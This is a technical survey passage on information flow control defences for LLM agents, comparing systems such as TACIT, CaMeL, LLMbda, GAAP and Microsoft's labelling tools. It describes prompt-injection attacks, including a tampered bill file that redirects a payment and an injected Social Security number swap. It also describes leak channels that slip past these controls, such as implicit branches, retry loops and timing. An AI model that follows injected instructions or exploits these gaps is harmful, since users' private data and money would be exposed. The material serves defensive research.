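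Odersky and colleagues argue that keeping private text out of the conversation gives TACIT an advantage over run-time labels. Their example is CaMeL, whose interpreter labels the values in a running script. If the script prints the date of birth into the conversation, the printed text has no label. The model can then write the date into its next script as an ordinary constant, which the interpreter will treat as public.

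The argument works against systems that label only the values in a program. FIDES also labels the conversation, so it keeps the date's label, though this causes some label creep. TACIT still has one clear advantage, since the date never reaches the company that hosts the main model.

### What TACIT's tests found

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and private documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user's own request was malicious. The user asked directly for secrets in five of these and pretended to have authority in the other six, for example as an administrator changing passwords in an emergency. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in wrappers and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared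 in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Leaks with wrappers | Leaks without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Without wrappers, the overall leak rate was 1.5% for Sonnet and 8.4% for MiniMax. The wrappers did not lower completion rates on ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with wrappers and 83.3% without, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with wrappers and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's lower score without wrappers is partly an artefact, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

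The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. Sonnet resisted every injection even without wrappers, so those 120 trials cannot show that the types helped it. The 131 trials were not a random sample of real attacks, because the designers of the defence also built the test. Even if they had been, finding no leaks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3%. Most of the attacks try to persuade the model, whose code must still get past the compiler. Some injections included ready-made Scala code, but finding a gap in the type system would take people who attack the compiler itself. A suite of this size can show that the software works as designed in these cases and that agents can do useful work with wrapped data.

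A second set of tests compared agents that wrote Scala with agents that made ordinary tool calls. τ²-bench simulates customer service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software issues. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Test | Model | Tool calls | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| τ²-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
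| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| τ²-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3 | 41.7 |

Writing Scala did little to hurt these models' performance, even though they had few examples of capture checking to learn from. But the customer service tools returned ordinary data, not wrapped data, so this part of the result shows that models can write typed code but gives little evidence of how well they work when the types hide the data.

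### Types that require run-time labels

TACIT's compiler checks everything about the wrapper before the script runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses types more indirectly. Its system, ELBA, provides a Haskell function called `agent`. When a program calls `agent`, a model writes Haskell code for the task, and the code runs only if it has the type required at that point in the program.

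In Haskell, the type of a computation shows what side effects it can have. If the program expects a plain integer, the model's code can calculate but cannot read files or send anything. A programmer can also define a type that permits only certain operations. In one test, agents could add entries to a bibliography only if the entries came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of their 925 citations was false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

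For private data, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, the Haskell library with one floating label for the whole computation. The type checker ensures only that the model's code goes through LIO, which compares the labels at run time. A script that compiles can therefore still fail after making some of its tool calls.

LIO can run part of a program separately to keep the main label low, and in ELBA that part can be another model call. A subagent could read the airline's page and return a labelled answer while the main agent remains trusted. Unlike the quarantined model in FIDES, the subagent can still use tools if its label allows the call. But ELBA's models read data directly in their prompts, so the labels limit what the agent does next without hiding a date of birth from the model's host.

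Zhou and colleagues prove that if a language enforces a property for all well-typed programs, the property still holds when those programs call `agent`. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that requests code from the model, checks the code's type and runs it. The resulting program makes the same tool calls and is itself well typed, so the language's existing guarantee applies to it. The theorem adds no protection of its own, so preventing leaks still depends on LIO and on someone choosing the right labels.

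In tests on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5), agents using ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks with policies switched on and 14 to 18 without. CaMeL completed only 4 to 6 with policies, but ELBA took about three times as long to run.

All four models resisted every AgentDojo attack even without policies, so the standard attacks could not test the defence. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by changing ELBA so that any subagent that read an injection received the attacker's text as its only instruction. Without policies, between 15.5% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 attacks succeeded, after a manual review of 29 runs that AgentDojo had misjudged. This is a better test of enforcement than TACIT's, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is.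 Here too, the policies reduced the share of completed tasks, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Filling a gap in a program

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a paper from the group that built TACIT, also put model calls inside a typed program, this time in Scala:

```scala
val message: String = agent("Write a check-in message for this booking")
```

The call marks a gap that the model has to fill with code. The model receives the task, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of the variables it may use. The compiler then checks the model's code as if a programmer had typed it at that point. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

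LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole, before any of it runs. If the first line sends an email and the last line returns a number where the program expects text, LACUNA rejects the code without sending the email, whereas Python would send it before the error appeared.

These checks alone do not prevent leaks, because a script that emails the date of birth to a stranger can have correct types. LACUNA prevents leaks through capture checking, which is optional. When capture checking is on, the code in a gap can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program.

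LACUNA also makes TACIT's wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the main model writes the function for `map` before the private contents are read. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model, which reads the contents and then writes further code. If a medical letter contains a table, for example, the local model can write code for that table. The new code must also be pure, so it cannot send the contents anywhere.

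The extra freedom requires a model that codes well. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% and 33.2%, respectively, and the compiler rejected 89% of the model's code in the telecom tasks.

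### Comparing the guarantees

Both Scala systems have been through AgentDojo's four standard settings. Zhao and colleagues set their results beside the published ones for CaMeL and TACIT. The middle columns show the percentage of user tasks completed:

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
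| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 1 |

Each system faced more than 900 attacks per model. TACIT's single failure was harmless, since the agent had quoted a hotel review that happened to name the attacker's preferred hotel. Zhao and colleagues note that LACUNA does not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs. For example, an agent that must send Slack messages can be tricked into sending the wrong one. TACIT's results here may also depend partly on the models. The instructions for this test mention side effects inside functions passed to `map`, which suggests the compiler did not track every tool as a capability.

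ELBA has the most general theorem, and LIO also has security proofs. Computer-checked proofs exist for the core of Scala's capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs one. *System Capybara* (2026) comes closer by proving, for a small core language, that well-typed code performs only the actions its capabilities authorise. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) proves a related result for a version that sorts capabilities into kinds. A bug in the real compiler could still let a leaking script through. LACUNA adds no proof and relies on the Scala compiler, which its designers tested with about 400 small programs.

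All three systems reject some harmless code. One of TACIT's agents wrote a function to print the first lines of ordinary files but left out the mark `^`, which shows that a parameter may carry capabilities. The compiler rejected the code although it revealed nothing private. The model can easily fix such errors by reading the compiler's message. In the τ²-bench tests, at most 7.93% of TACIT's scripts needed a retry. A rejection is more serious when rewriting the code cannot help, as with the email to the airline in TACIT or the Slack tasks that ELBA's policies rule out.

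TACIT requires the least change to existing software, because the agent can be written in any language and only its scripts must be in Scala. The shared library is about 1,000 lines, and each new set of tools needs up to a few hundred more. ELBA and LACUNA cover more of the application, but programmers have to write the surrounding program in Haskell or Scala. With LACUNA, they must also decide which capabilities are available at each gap, and an attacker can exploit any capability they include unnecessarily.

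Converting existing Scala code to use capture checking seems manageable. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that Scala's standard collections library, about 30,000 lines, needed only small and simple changes. A company might still hesitate to depend on the feature, which Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* page describes as "still highly experimental and unstable".

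## Where do the guarantees for generated code stop?

The typed languages in the previous section come with proofs for parts of their design, but Garby and colleagues argue that a guarantee covers only the flows a system tracks, and that systems rarely track every flow. Their main examples come from CaMeL, in which a model writes a script in a restricted form of Python and an interpreter labels the values as the script runs.

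### Two gaps in CaMeL

CaMeL keeps a program-counter label, so if a script sends an email only when the user's balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email. But when a branch would change a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the branch runs, so it doesn't catch the leak in Fenton's example.

The second gap is the retry loop, which is ordinary Python running outside the interpreter. When a script fails, the loop prompts the model for a new one and runs it. Whether the policy blocked a script can depend on private data, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Termination-insensitive noninterference allows such a leak in a single run, but over repeated attempts the bits can add up to the whole secret. The loop also starts each attempt without labels, although the new script depends on error messages from the last one. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the leak, but this gives no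 formal guarantee. According to Stanley and colleagues, CaMeL makes up to 10 attempts by default, which limits the leak from one task but not the total over many tasks.

Garby and colleagues also found that when a script inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. They attribute these faults to the lack of a formal definition of CaMeL's language rather than to careless programming. Without one, the only full description of the label rules is the interpreter's Python code, which is hard to audit. CaMeL's designers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

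### A language that labels the conversation

Garby and colleagues' remedy is LLMbda, a small programming language that can express the whole agent, including its retry loop. A program can send the model a prompt, receive an answer, and copy or clear the conversation. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent. If the model's answer is code, that code runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. So if the conversation contains an untrusted web page when the model generates a script, everything the script computes is labeled untrusted.

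The conversation needs these rules because a program can use the model's memory like a variable. This script, adapted from their example, never puts the date of birth in a prompt:

```python
tell_model("Remember: the passenger is an adult.")
if dob.year > 2008:
    tell_model("Correction: the passenger is a minor.")
note = ask_model("Adult or minor? Answer in one word.")
email.send(to=address, body=note)
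```

LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations, so it stops the run at the correction, where the program would write to a public conversation under a private program-counter label. As with variables, a stranger can still learn something from whether the email arrives, but only once per run.

LLMbda needs no special construct to quarantine a model. The program copies the conversation, clears the copy, uses it to query the model about the untrusted page, and then returns to the original. The answer keeps the page's label, and the page's text never enters the original conversation.

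### Comparing probabilities

Language models answer at random, so two runs with the same private data can produce different emails. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the results. Let μ₁(q) and μ₂(q) be the probabilities that an observer sees result q when the program starts with one secret or another. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program never finishes. The two are *compatible* if some third set of probabilities ω, which also adds up to at most 1, satisfies

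μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₂(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

Suppose a script sends the word "adult" to a stranger 90% of the time for a user born in 1990 and 60% of the time for one born in 2012, and otherwise hangs. An ω that assigns "adult" a probability of 90% covers both users, so the definition allows this script. If the script instead always finished and named the correct age group 90% of the time, ω would have to assign "adult" and "minor" a probability of 90% each. These add up to 180%, so the script would violate the definition.

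The main theorem establishes this kind of termination-insensitive noninterference for every LLMbda program, including those that generate and run code. The proof constructs ω from a version of the program that skips each computation as soon as it depends on private data. This version behaves the same whatever the secret is and finishes at least as often as the original, so its probabilities cover both μ₁ and μ₂.

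The theorem also limits how much the two sets of probabilities can differ. Half the sum of the differences is at most the average chance of not finishing. In the first example, half the sum is 15% and the limit is (10% + 40%) / 2 = 25%. If a program always finishes, the two sets must be equal.

Garby and colleagues wrote both the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the theorems apply to the same program that runs the agents. But the proofs treat the network call to the model as a black box and assume that each answer depends only on the conversation sent. A provider that kept text from earlier conversations and used it in later answers would violate that assumption.

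The theorem also covers only the result at the end of a run. In LLMbda, tools change a record of the outside world that the program carries with it. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because real tools send emails while a program is still running. Askarov and colleagues showed how much a program can leak through a series of outputs. If other software restarted an LLMbda program whenever it stopped, CaMeL's second gap would reappear at the level of that software.

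### Endorsement in plain sight

Some tasks, such as paying the amount on a bill, require a trusted action to use untrusted data. LLMbda programs can do this with an `endorse` instruction, which makes the exception visible to a reviewer. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken confidentiality. If a program endorses a secret password, the password becomes trusted but stays secret.

An attacker gains little by getting a model to write `endorse`. Code that a model writes after reading untrusted text runs under an untrusted program-counter label, and nothing it endorses can become more trusted than that label. This protection fails if the program endorsed the text before the model read it. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that marks each endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again.

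Another version endorses only values from a fixed list. This limits an attacker's influence much as the fixed answer formats in FIDES do, though no formal bound has been proved yet. A fixed list works for a topic such as "baggage" or "meals", but not for the account number on a bill.

### Two successful attacks on a sound system

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda, called Randori, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori avoids CaMeL's retry problem by having the model first write and correct its script on invented data, with tools that change nothing. The model then writes a final version for the real account. Failed practice attempts cannot reveal the user's data because they never had access to it.

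The table shows the percentage of 16 user tasks that each agent completed without an attack, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7 | not tested | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | not tested | 37.5 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and more than CaMeL did with them. Randori enforces looser policies than CaMeL, which may explain part of that lead. The comparison used only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

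The researchers then combined each task with nine prompt injections and ran every combination three times with each of the three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 on the same combination of task and injection. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The script endorsed what it read so that the payment tool would accept it, and the money went to the attacker.

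These results are consistent with the theorems. The user told the agent to act on the file, and the script did so with an explicit endorsement. No private data reached anyone who was not allowed to see it. Labels can show that the payment details came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine. Without endorsement, the system blocks both the attack and the user's genuine bills.

The other 1,294 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, so the theorems are a better reason to trust Randori than its score. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that a script for the user's task would never call, so it fails regardless of the labels. That leaves 423 runs in which the attack could plausibly work. But even with its policy checks switched off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 279 of 282 such runs, so most of these attacks fail without any enforcement.

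CaMeL without checks also failed in two runs that should have been easy. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The model wrote a script that could call any tool the file named, so the attacker could choose the tools even though the model had not read the file when it wrote the script. Keeping untrusted text away from the model is therefore not enough if the script follows instructions in that text.

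### What GAAP's guarantee covers

Stanley and colleagues make a stronger privacy claim for GAAP. They claim that an attacker learns no private data beyond what the user has permitted, even if the attacker sees every prompt, controls everything the model writes and runs some of the outside services. GAAP analyses a Python script before running it to find out which private data could reach each tool call. Before each call runs, GAAP checks whether the user has given permission to share that type of data with that recipient, and prompts her if there is no permission.

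They call GAAP's guarantee deterministic because no language model judges whether a disclosure is acceptable. This has a clear advantage over asking a model. In one of their three attacks, an injected instruction tells the agent to use the user's Social Security number wherever it needs her phone number. GAAP labels the number according to the database entry it came from, whatever the script calls it. Two defences that rely on a model's judgement approved every email that contained the swapped number. GAAP blocked this attack and the other two in tests on 20 tasks, although the swapped number was relevant to only two of them.

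A deterministic check can still miss a kind of flow, and if it does, it misses it every time. All three attacks copy a private number into a tool call, so they test only explicit flows. GAAP's prototype uses Pyre, the Python type checker that includes Pysa, with additions for tool calls. Stanley and colleagues do not say whether the analysis follows implicit flows, which taint analyses usually ignore.

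If it does not, GAAP guarantees much less than claimed. The script that sends a stranger "adult" or "minor" copies no private data, so GAAP would let it run without asking the user. An attacker who controls the model's code could use the loop that fills `guess` to obtain the full date of birth. GAAP could then guarantee at most explicit secrecy, which is weakest against the attacker that Stanley and colleagues assume.

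Private branches are also likely in benign scripts. In an example from Stanley and colleagues, a quarantined model checks whether a report is complete, and the script emails it to the user's manager only if it is. The manager receives the whole report, so he learns little more from the branch. But if the script instead sent a client the message "The report will be late" whenever the report was incomplete, the client would learn something about a private file, and only an analysis of implicit flows would detect this.

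Reflection and Python's other dynamic features raise a similar question, because they can hide which private value a script reads or which tool it calls. Stanley and colleagues do not say how GAAP treats such scripts. The guarantee also requires that the script can reach the outside world only through the tool calls GAAP intercepts. If the script could open a network connection with Python's standard library, it could send data without GAAP checking it.

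*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same objection to CaMeL's language, arguing that dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection prevent strong guarantees about information flow. It proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. Such a language is easier to analyse but less familiar to the model that has to write it. Garby and colleagues list LLMbda's novelty and lack of built-in error handling among Randori's disadvantages.

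### What each system takes on trust

The systems differ in which parts have to work correctly and which parts an attacker may control:

| System | Must work correctly | May be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP | flow analysis, databases, tool annotations | main model, user's prompt, outside services |
| TACIT | Scala compiler, library, runtime, local model for private text | main model, its scripts, outside content |
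| LLMbda, no endorsement | interpreter, tool library and its labels | main model, outside content |
| CaMeL | interpreter, labels, policies, main model until it reads untrusted data | outside content |

The guarantee in every row depends on data being labeled correctly where it enters. In LLMbda, the developer of the tool library has to label each source and put a check at each sink, and the theorems provide no way to detect a mistake in either. GAAP reduces this risk by treating the result of every tool call as private unless it is annotated otherwise.

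GAAP's annotations describe who receives the data in a call and which data a service might return later. If an airline is wrongly annotated as never returning a passport number, GAAP leaves the passport label off the airline's confirmation, and the user could forward it to a friend without being warned. Stanley and colleagues propose that an open community write and check the annotations. When an annotation is missing, GAAP assumes that the service may return everything it has received, which is safe but leads to more questions for the user.

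The names of entries in GAAP's private database are public, and the main model sees them. A script can ask the user to add an entry and chooses its name, so it could build the name out of private data, such as "guardian of a passenger born in 2012". GAAP asks the user before adding an entry, so preventing this leak depends on her noticing that the name itself reveals something.

The user also has to keep private data out of her prompts, because GAAP sends them straight to the model. She should write "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" and not "As a 20-year-old, am I eligible to vote?" She can easily break this rule by pasting in an email or a booking confirmation. Stanley and colleagues suggest removing private data from prompts automatically, or asking the user for permission to share the prompt itself, but GAAP does neither yet.

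A different weak point in TACIT is that a script may start any other program on a list of permitted commands. The Scala compiler cannot check what such a program does, so the guarantee then depends on the list. For example, a general command for displaying files could read a private document and return it as ordinary text, without the wrapper. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend permitting only specific safe commands and running TACIT inside a sandbox.

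### Timing and other damage

None of these guarantees covers everything an observer can measure. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing and termination, and note that a script could reveal a bit of private data by taking longer for some values than for others. LLMbda's theorem does not cover runs that do not finish. Stanley and colleagues concede that an attacker learns when the user sends prompts and in what order. They do not mention the timing of a script's tool calls, but an attacker who writes the script could leak private data through the delay between two emails, as in the earlier example.

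Even perfect confidentiality would leave the user open to other harm, such as the cancelled booking that GAAP would not prevent. In one of Stanley and colleagues' test tasks, a script changes a stadium's capacity in a database, and an injected instruction could make it write the wrong number. In another, the agent orders a coffee by following instructions in a file. If the user has already allowed the restaurant to receive her details, a tampered file could make the agent order fifty coffees without any prompt from GAAP.

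Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that enforces integrity. This would prevent some of the damage, but Randori's two failures show that such a system still has to trust some of the data a user asks it to act on. Neither kind of label prevents ordinary mistakes. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that compares confidential contracts and summarises the changes. The agent could miss the most important change even though its script would pass every type check.

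## Who uses information flow control, and what does it cost them?

Programmers have used weaker forms of flow tracking for decades, mostly to find mistakes in software they trusted. Their experience is a useful guide to the burden of using labels outside research.

### Perl's taint mode

The programming language Perl has a taint mode that, according to its documentation, switches on automatically when a program runs with more privileges than the person who started it. Programmers can also turn it on for other programs. In this mode, Perl marks command-line arguments, environment variables and everything read from files as tainted. It stops the program if tainted data reaches a shell command or an operation that changes files, directories or processes.

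In Perl, "tainted" means untrusted, not secret. Suppose a Perl version of the check-in script reads the date of birth and the airline's email address from files. If the script puts the address into a shell command that starts a mail program, Perl stops the script, because the address could contain a second command. But Perl does not check what a program passes to `print`, so a script with an open connection to the mail program can print the date of birth into the message.

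Taint mode also ignores calls made through reflection. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes taint checking as a way to find risky places in a program and warns that it does not prevent harm by itself. Support for taint mode slows down every Perl program, including those that never turn it on. Since version 5.18, Perl can be compiled without it.

### Taint analysis in code review

Facebook, now Meta, uses static taint analysis to look for security and privacy bugs in its programmers' code. Its analyser Zoncolan can process over 100 million lines of Hack, the language of the Facebook website, in less than 30 minutes, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. Zoncolan runs on every change a programmer submits, and a security engineer on call can comment before the change goes live. Facebook also uses Zoncolan to block changes that it flags as insecure with high confidence (Facebook,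 2021). For each new rule, a security engineer checks the first results and suggests how to remove false positives.

Zoncolan detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than manual reviews or reports from outside researchers did. Engineers acted on over 80% of its reports, and the company knew of about 11 bugs that the tool missed. These figures don't measure precision and recall, because engineers may rewrite harmless code to clear a warning, and the count of missed bugs excludes any that no one has found.

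A tool with these limits is still worth running at Facebook, because human reviewers, run-time monitoring and outside researchers may catch what it misses. Generated code often has no such additional checks. If nobody reads the check-in script before it runs, a leak that the analysis misses will probably happen.

### Limiting what data is for

Meta's Policy Zones is a full information flow control system that labels data, propagates the labels and blocks prohibited flows. It enforces *purpose limitation*, the principle that a company may use data only for the purposes it has stated. Meta first relied on `if` statements and access lists wherever code used the data. Engineers had to audit these checks repeatedly as the code changed and keep data for different purposes in separate tables (Meta, 2024).

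Meta (2025) describes how Policy Zones works in its data warehouse, where most jobs are queries in the database language SQL. Suppose a table of message delivery times carries the label `MESSAGING_DATA`, and a daily query counts each user's messages and stores the totals in a second table:

1. A parser works out which tables the query reads and writes.
2. A policy service checks that the second table also carries `MESSAGING_DATA` and that the label allows the job's purpose.
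3. If the flow is allowed, the service issues a cryptographically signed token.
4. The warehouse's permission service checks the token before it gives access to the data.

Policy Zones analyses tens of millions of flows a day, across hundreds of thousands of different queries. When a job trains a model, the whole job and everything it produces take the label of the data it reads. This resembles the floating label in LIO.

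Label creep occurs here too. If a query incidentally touches messaging data, its output inherits the restriction, even if the output contains nothing about messages. Engineers can use *reclassification*, Meta's version of declassification, to stop the label from spreading. Each label has its own rules for this, such as requiring a privacy-preserving transformation of the data or a review by an expert.

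SQL makes the tracking easier because the inputs and outputs are written in the query. Some jobs contain ordinary program code, which the parser cannot read. Policy Zones can log what such a job reads and connect it to what the job later writes, but Meta still keeps some of this processing in separate silos. A Python script written by an agent is closer to these jobs than to an SQL query.

The system took years to integrate. A complex privacy requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, who have to find the relevant data, trace where it goes and fix each forbidden flow. The first checks used too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems, and several redesigns made them ten times more efficient. Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, lists three early designs that Meta had to rework:

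- passing policies automatically from one service to the next;
- using a single policy for every privacy requirement;
- checking every caller of a data store at one point on the server.

### Why full flow-control languages remain rare

Languages that enforce flow control throughout a program, such as Jif, have had little use in industry. A company that adopted one would face several of the difficulties that Meta's engineers had, though the engineers were not trying to explain why these languages are rarely used.

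The amount of existing software makes it hard to adopt a programming language with labels. Meta added Policy Zones to systems written in Hack, C++, Python and other languages, and rewriting them all in a language with labels would be a far larger job. Expressive policies are also hard to work with. Meta's first policy language could describe intricate rules and needed no reclassification, but engineers struggled to understand why it had blocked a flow. Meta replaced it with flat, readable labels and moved the exceptions into the reclassification system. Myers and Liskov's labels, with their owners, readers and rights to act for others, are among the more expressive kinds.

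Waye (2025), a Meta engineer who knows the academic work well from his doctorate under Stephen Chong, names further challenges in *Policy Zones*, including how to translate privacy rules into code, how finely to label data and how to manage reclassification. A better compiler would not remove these problems, because people would still have to decide what the rules are.

Companies may also value early warnings more than proofs. Facebook's RacerD, which looks for errors in programs that do several things at once, was first meant to prove that programs had no such errors. Engineers who were about to restructure the Android app needed help sooner, so RacerD's designers gave up that goal and built a fast bug finder. The false positives that King and colleagues found when they enforced noninterference suggest that a strict flow checker would face similar pressure.

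### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's agent software

In 2026, Microsoft published several prototypes that bring its FIDES research into software for building agents. They put labels in MCP's metadata fields, which existing programs can ignore. A label can cover a whole tool call or result, or a single field inside it. For example, in a call that posts a message, the text can have its own list of permitted readers while the rest of the call has another label. A server can use the same kind of metadata to publish a policy for each tool.

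Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub added labels to GitHub's MCP server. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Someone could still paste a malicious email into a private repository, where it would count as trusted. Each label covers a whole result, and users have to request the labels with a setting. GitHub's code package *ifc* (2026) only defines the labels, so enforcement has to happen elsewhere.

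GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, can enforce information flow rules if the user turns on an experimental flag. It keeps one label for the conversation, updates the label after each tool result and checks it before later tool calls. The published version covered only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server, so it did not protect an agent that reads mail through another server.

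Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents, has a broader module. It offers FIDES's variables and quarantined model for untrusted results, and it can block a forbidden call or ask the user. Microsoft announced the module as an experimental feature in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026). In June, Microsoft's documentation still described it as experimental and available only for Python, with a version planned for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform.

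The module sorts data into public, private and user identity, and each tool declares the highest level it may send. This is less precise than a list of readers. If `email.send` may carry identity data, the level alone does not distinguish the airline's address from the stranger's. A developer could provide a narrower tool that writes only to the airline.

Forgotten labels are another weakness. In May, Microsoft said that the module treated a tool without a label as trusted and public. The June documentation gives untrusted and public as the default for tool results, and describes this as failing safely. This default is safe against prompt injection but does not protect privacy. If a developer forgets to label `store.read`, the module treats the date of birth as public, and the confidentiality check lets it leave. Only a rule against untrusted data could still block the call.

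Labels can also go missing during a run. In a change to its MCP server, GitHub tested the case where the server cannot find out whether a repository is private. The expected behaviour was to omit the label. A client that treats unlabelled data as public would then leave a private repository's data unprotected.

For servers without labels, Microsoft released an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the server. For each tool, somebody has to describe the structure of its results, write a Python function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft had done this only for selected tools in its own office services. It also suggests a method that takes less work, based on hints that MCP tools may already include. For example, a read-only tool that contacts no outside parties could always run, while a destructive one could always require the user's approval.

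GitHub has a separate gateway for Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on repositories. According to GitHub's release notes, one update replaced a general "secret" tag with a label that names the private repository. With the general tag alone, a policy could not distinguish data from two private repositories. GitHub says the people who run the gateway can also list trusted and blocked users, or let a maintainer mark an item as approved. This gives them precise control, but someone has to maintain each list.

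Microsoft has since placed more emphasis on permissions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes an October announcement of permissions that cover only an approved task and expire when it ends. With these permissions, an agent could not open the private store after finishing a check-in. But it still needs both the store and the mail service during check-in, so the original leak remains possible.

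### One label for a whole tool

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a simpler gateway called SAMOS. A developer or administrator gives each tool two high-or-low labels, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the confidentiality of where it writes. They can also note what else the tool needs, such as network or file access. All calls pass through the gateway, which keeps one label for the session. Ntousakis argues that labelling individual pieces of data is hard to scale, and cites a count of over 16,000 registered MCP servers.

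His case study is the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated against GitHub's server. The agent first reads public issues, which gives the session a low label. When the agent then follows the planted instructions and tries to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the request.

This rule stops the attack but would also stop legitimate work. If `web.fetch` has a low label and `store.read` a high one, an agent that has fetched the airline's page cannot read the date of birth. Reading the store first may not help, because SAMOS can also forbid flows from a high tool to a low tool that has network access. SAMOS has no labels for trust, so in this case it effectively treats public data as dangerous.

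A tool that opens both public and private repositories does not fit one label. Ntousakis suggests either splitting it in two or having it return a label with each result, which is what GitHub's server does. The systems differ less in practice than Microsoft's support for individual fields suggests:

| System | What receives a label | Who does the labelling | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | whole tools and the session | tool developer or administrator | mixed data from one tool |
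| GitHub server with Copilot CLI | whole results and the conversation | GitHub | other servers and some GitHub tools |
| Agent Framework | items in a result and the conversation | developer of each tool | no lists of readers |
| Microsoft's gateway | individual fields | whoever configures each tool | tools that nobody has configured |

Suppose `store.read` returns a record with a date of birth and a meal preference. If each field has its own label, an agent can send the meal preference to a caterer and withhold the date of birth. SAMOS has to treat both as confidential, but its administrator needs only two labels for the tool. The thesis does not measure how many ordinary tasks this coarser rule blocks.

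### Blocked tasks and repeated questions

Strict labels block legitimate work, as Costa and colleagues found on AgentDojo. Meta limits this disruption by simulating a new label before enforcing it. Its tools show which jobs would break and suspend enforcement for those flows while engineers repair them.

Agent Framework has a comparable dry-run mode that tracks labels but blocks nothing. A developer can use it to find badly labelled tools before users encounter them. It is less informative about generated code, because a later script may combine the same tools in a way that no trial run covered.

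Asking the user for approval lets some tasks proceed that would otherwise be blocked, but it takes her attention. Microsoft claims that frequent approvals make people less vigilant, which is plausible, but its post cites no study. Invariant Labs described users' habit of switching to "Always Allow", which is consistent with Microsoft's claim, but didn't measure how common it is.

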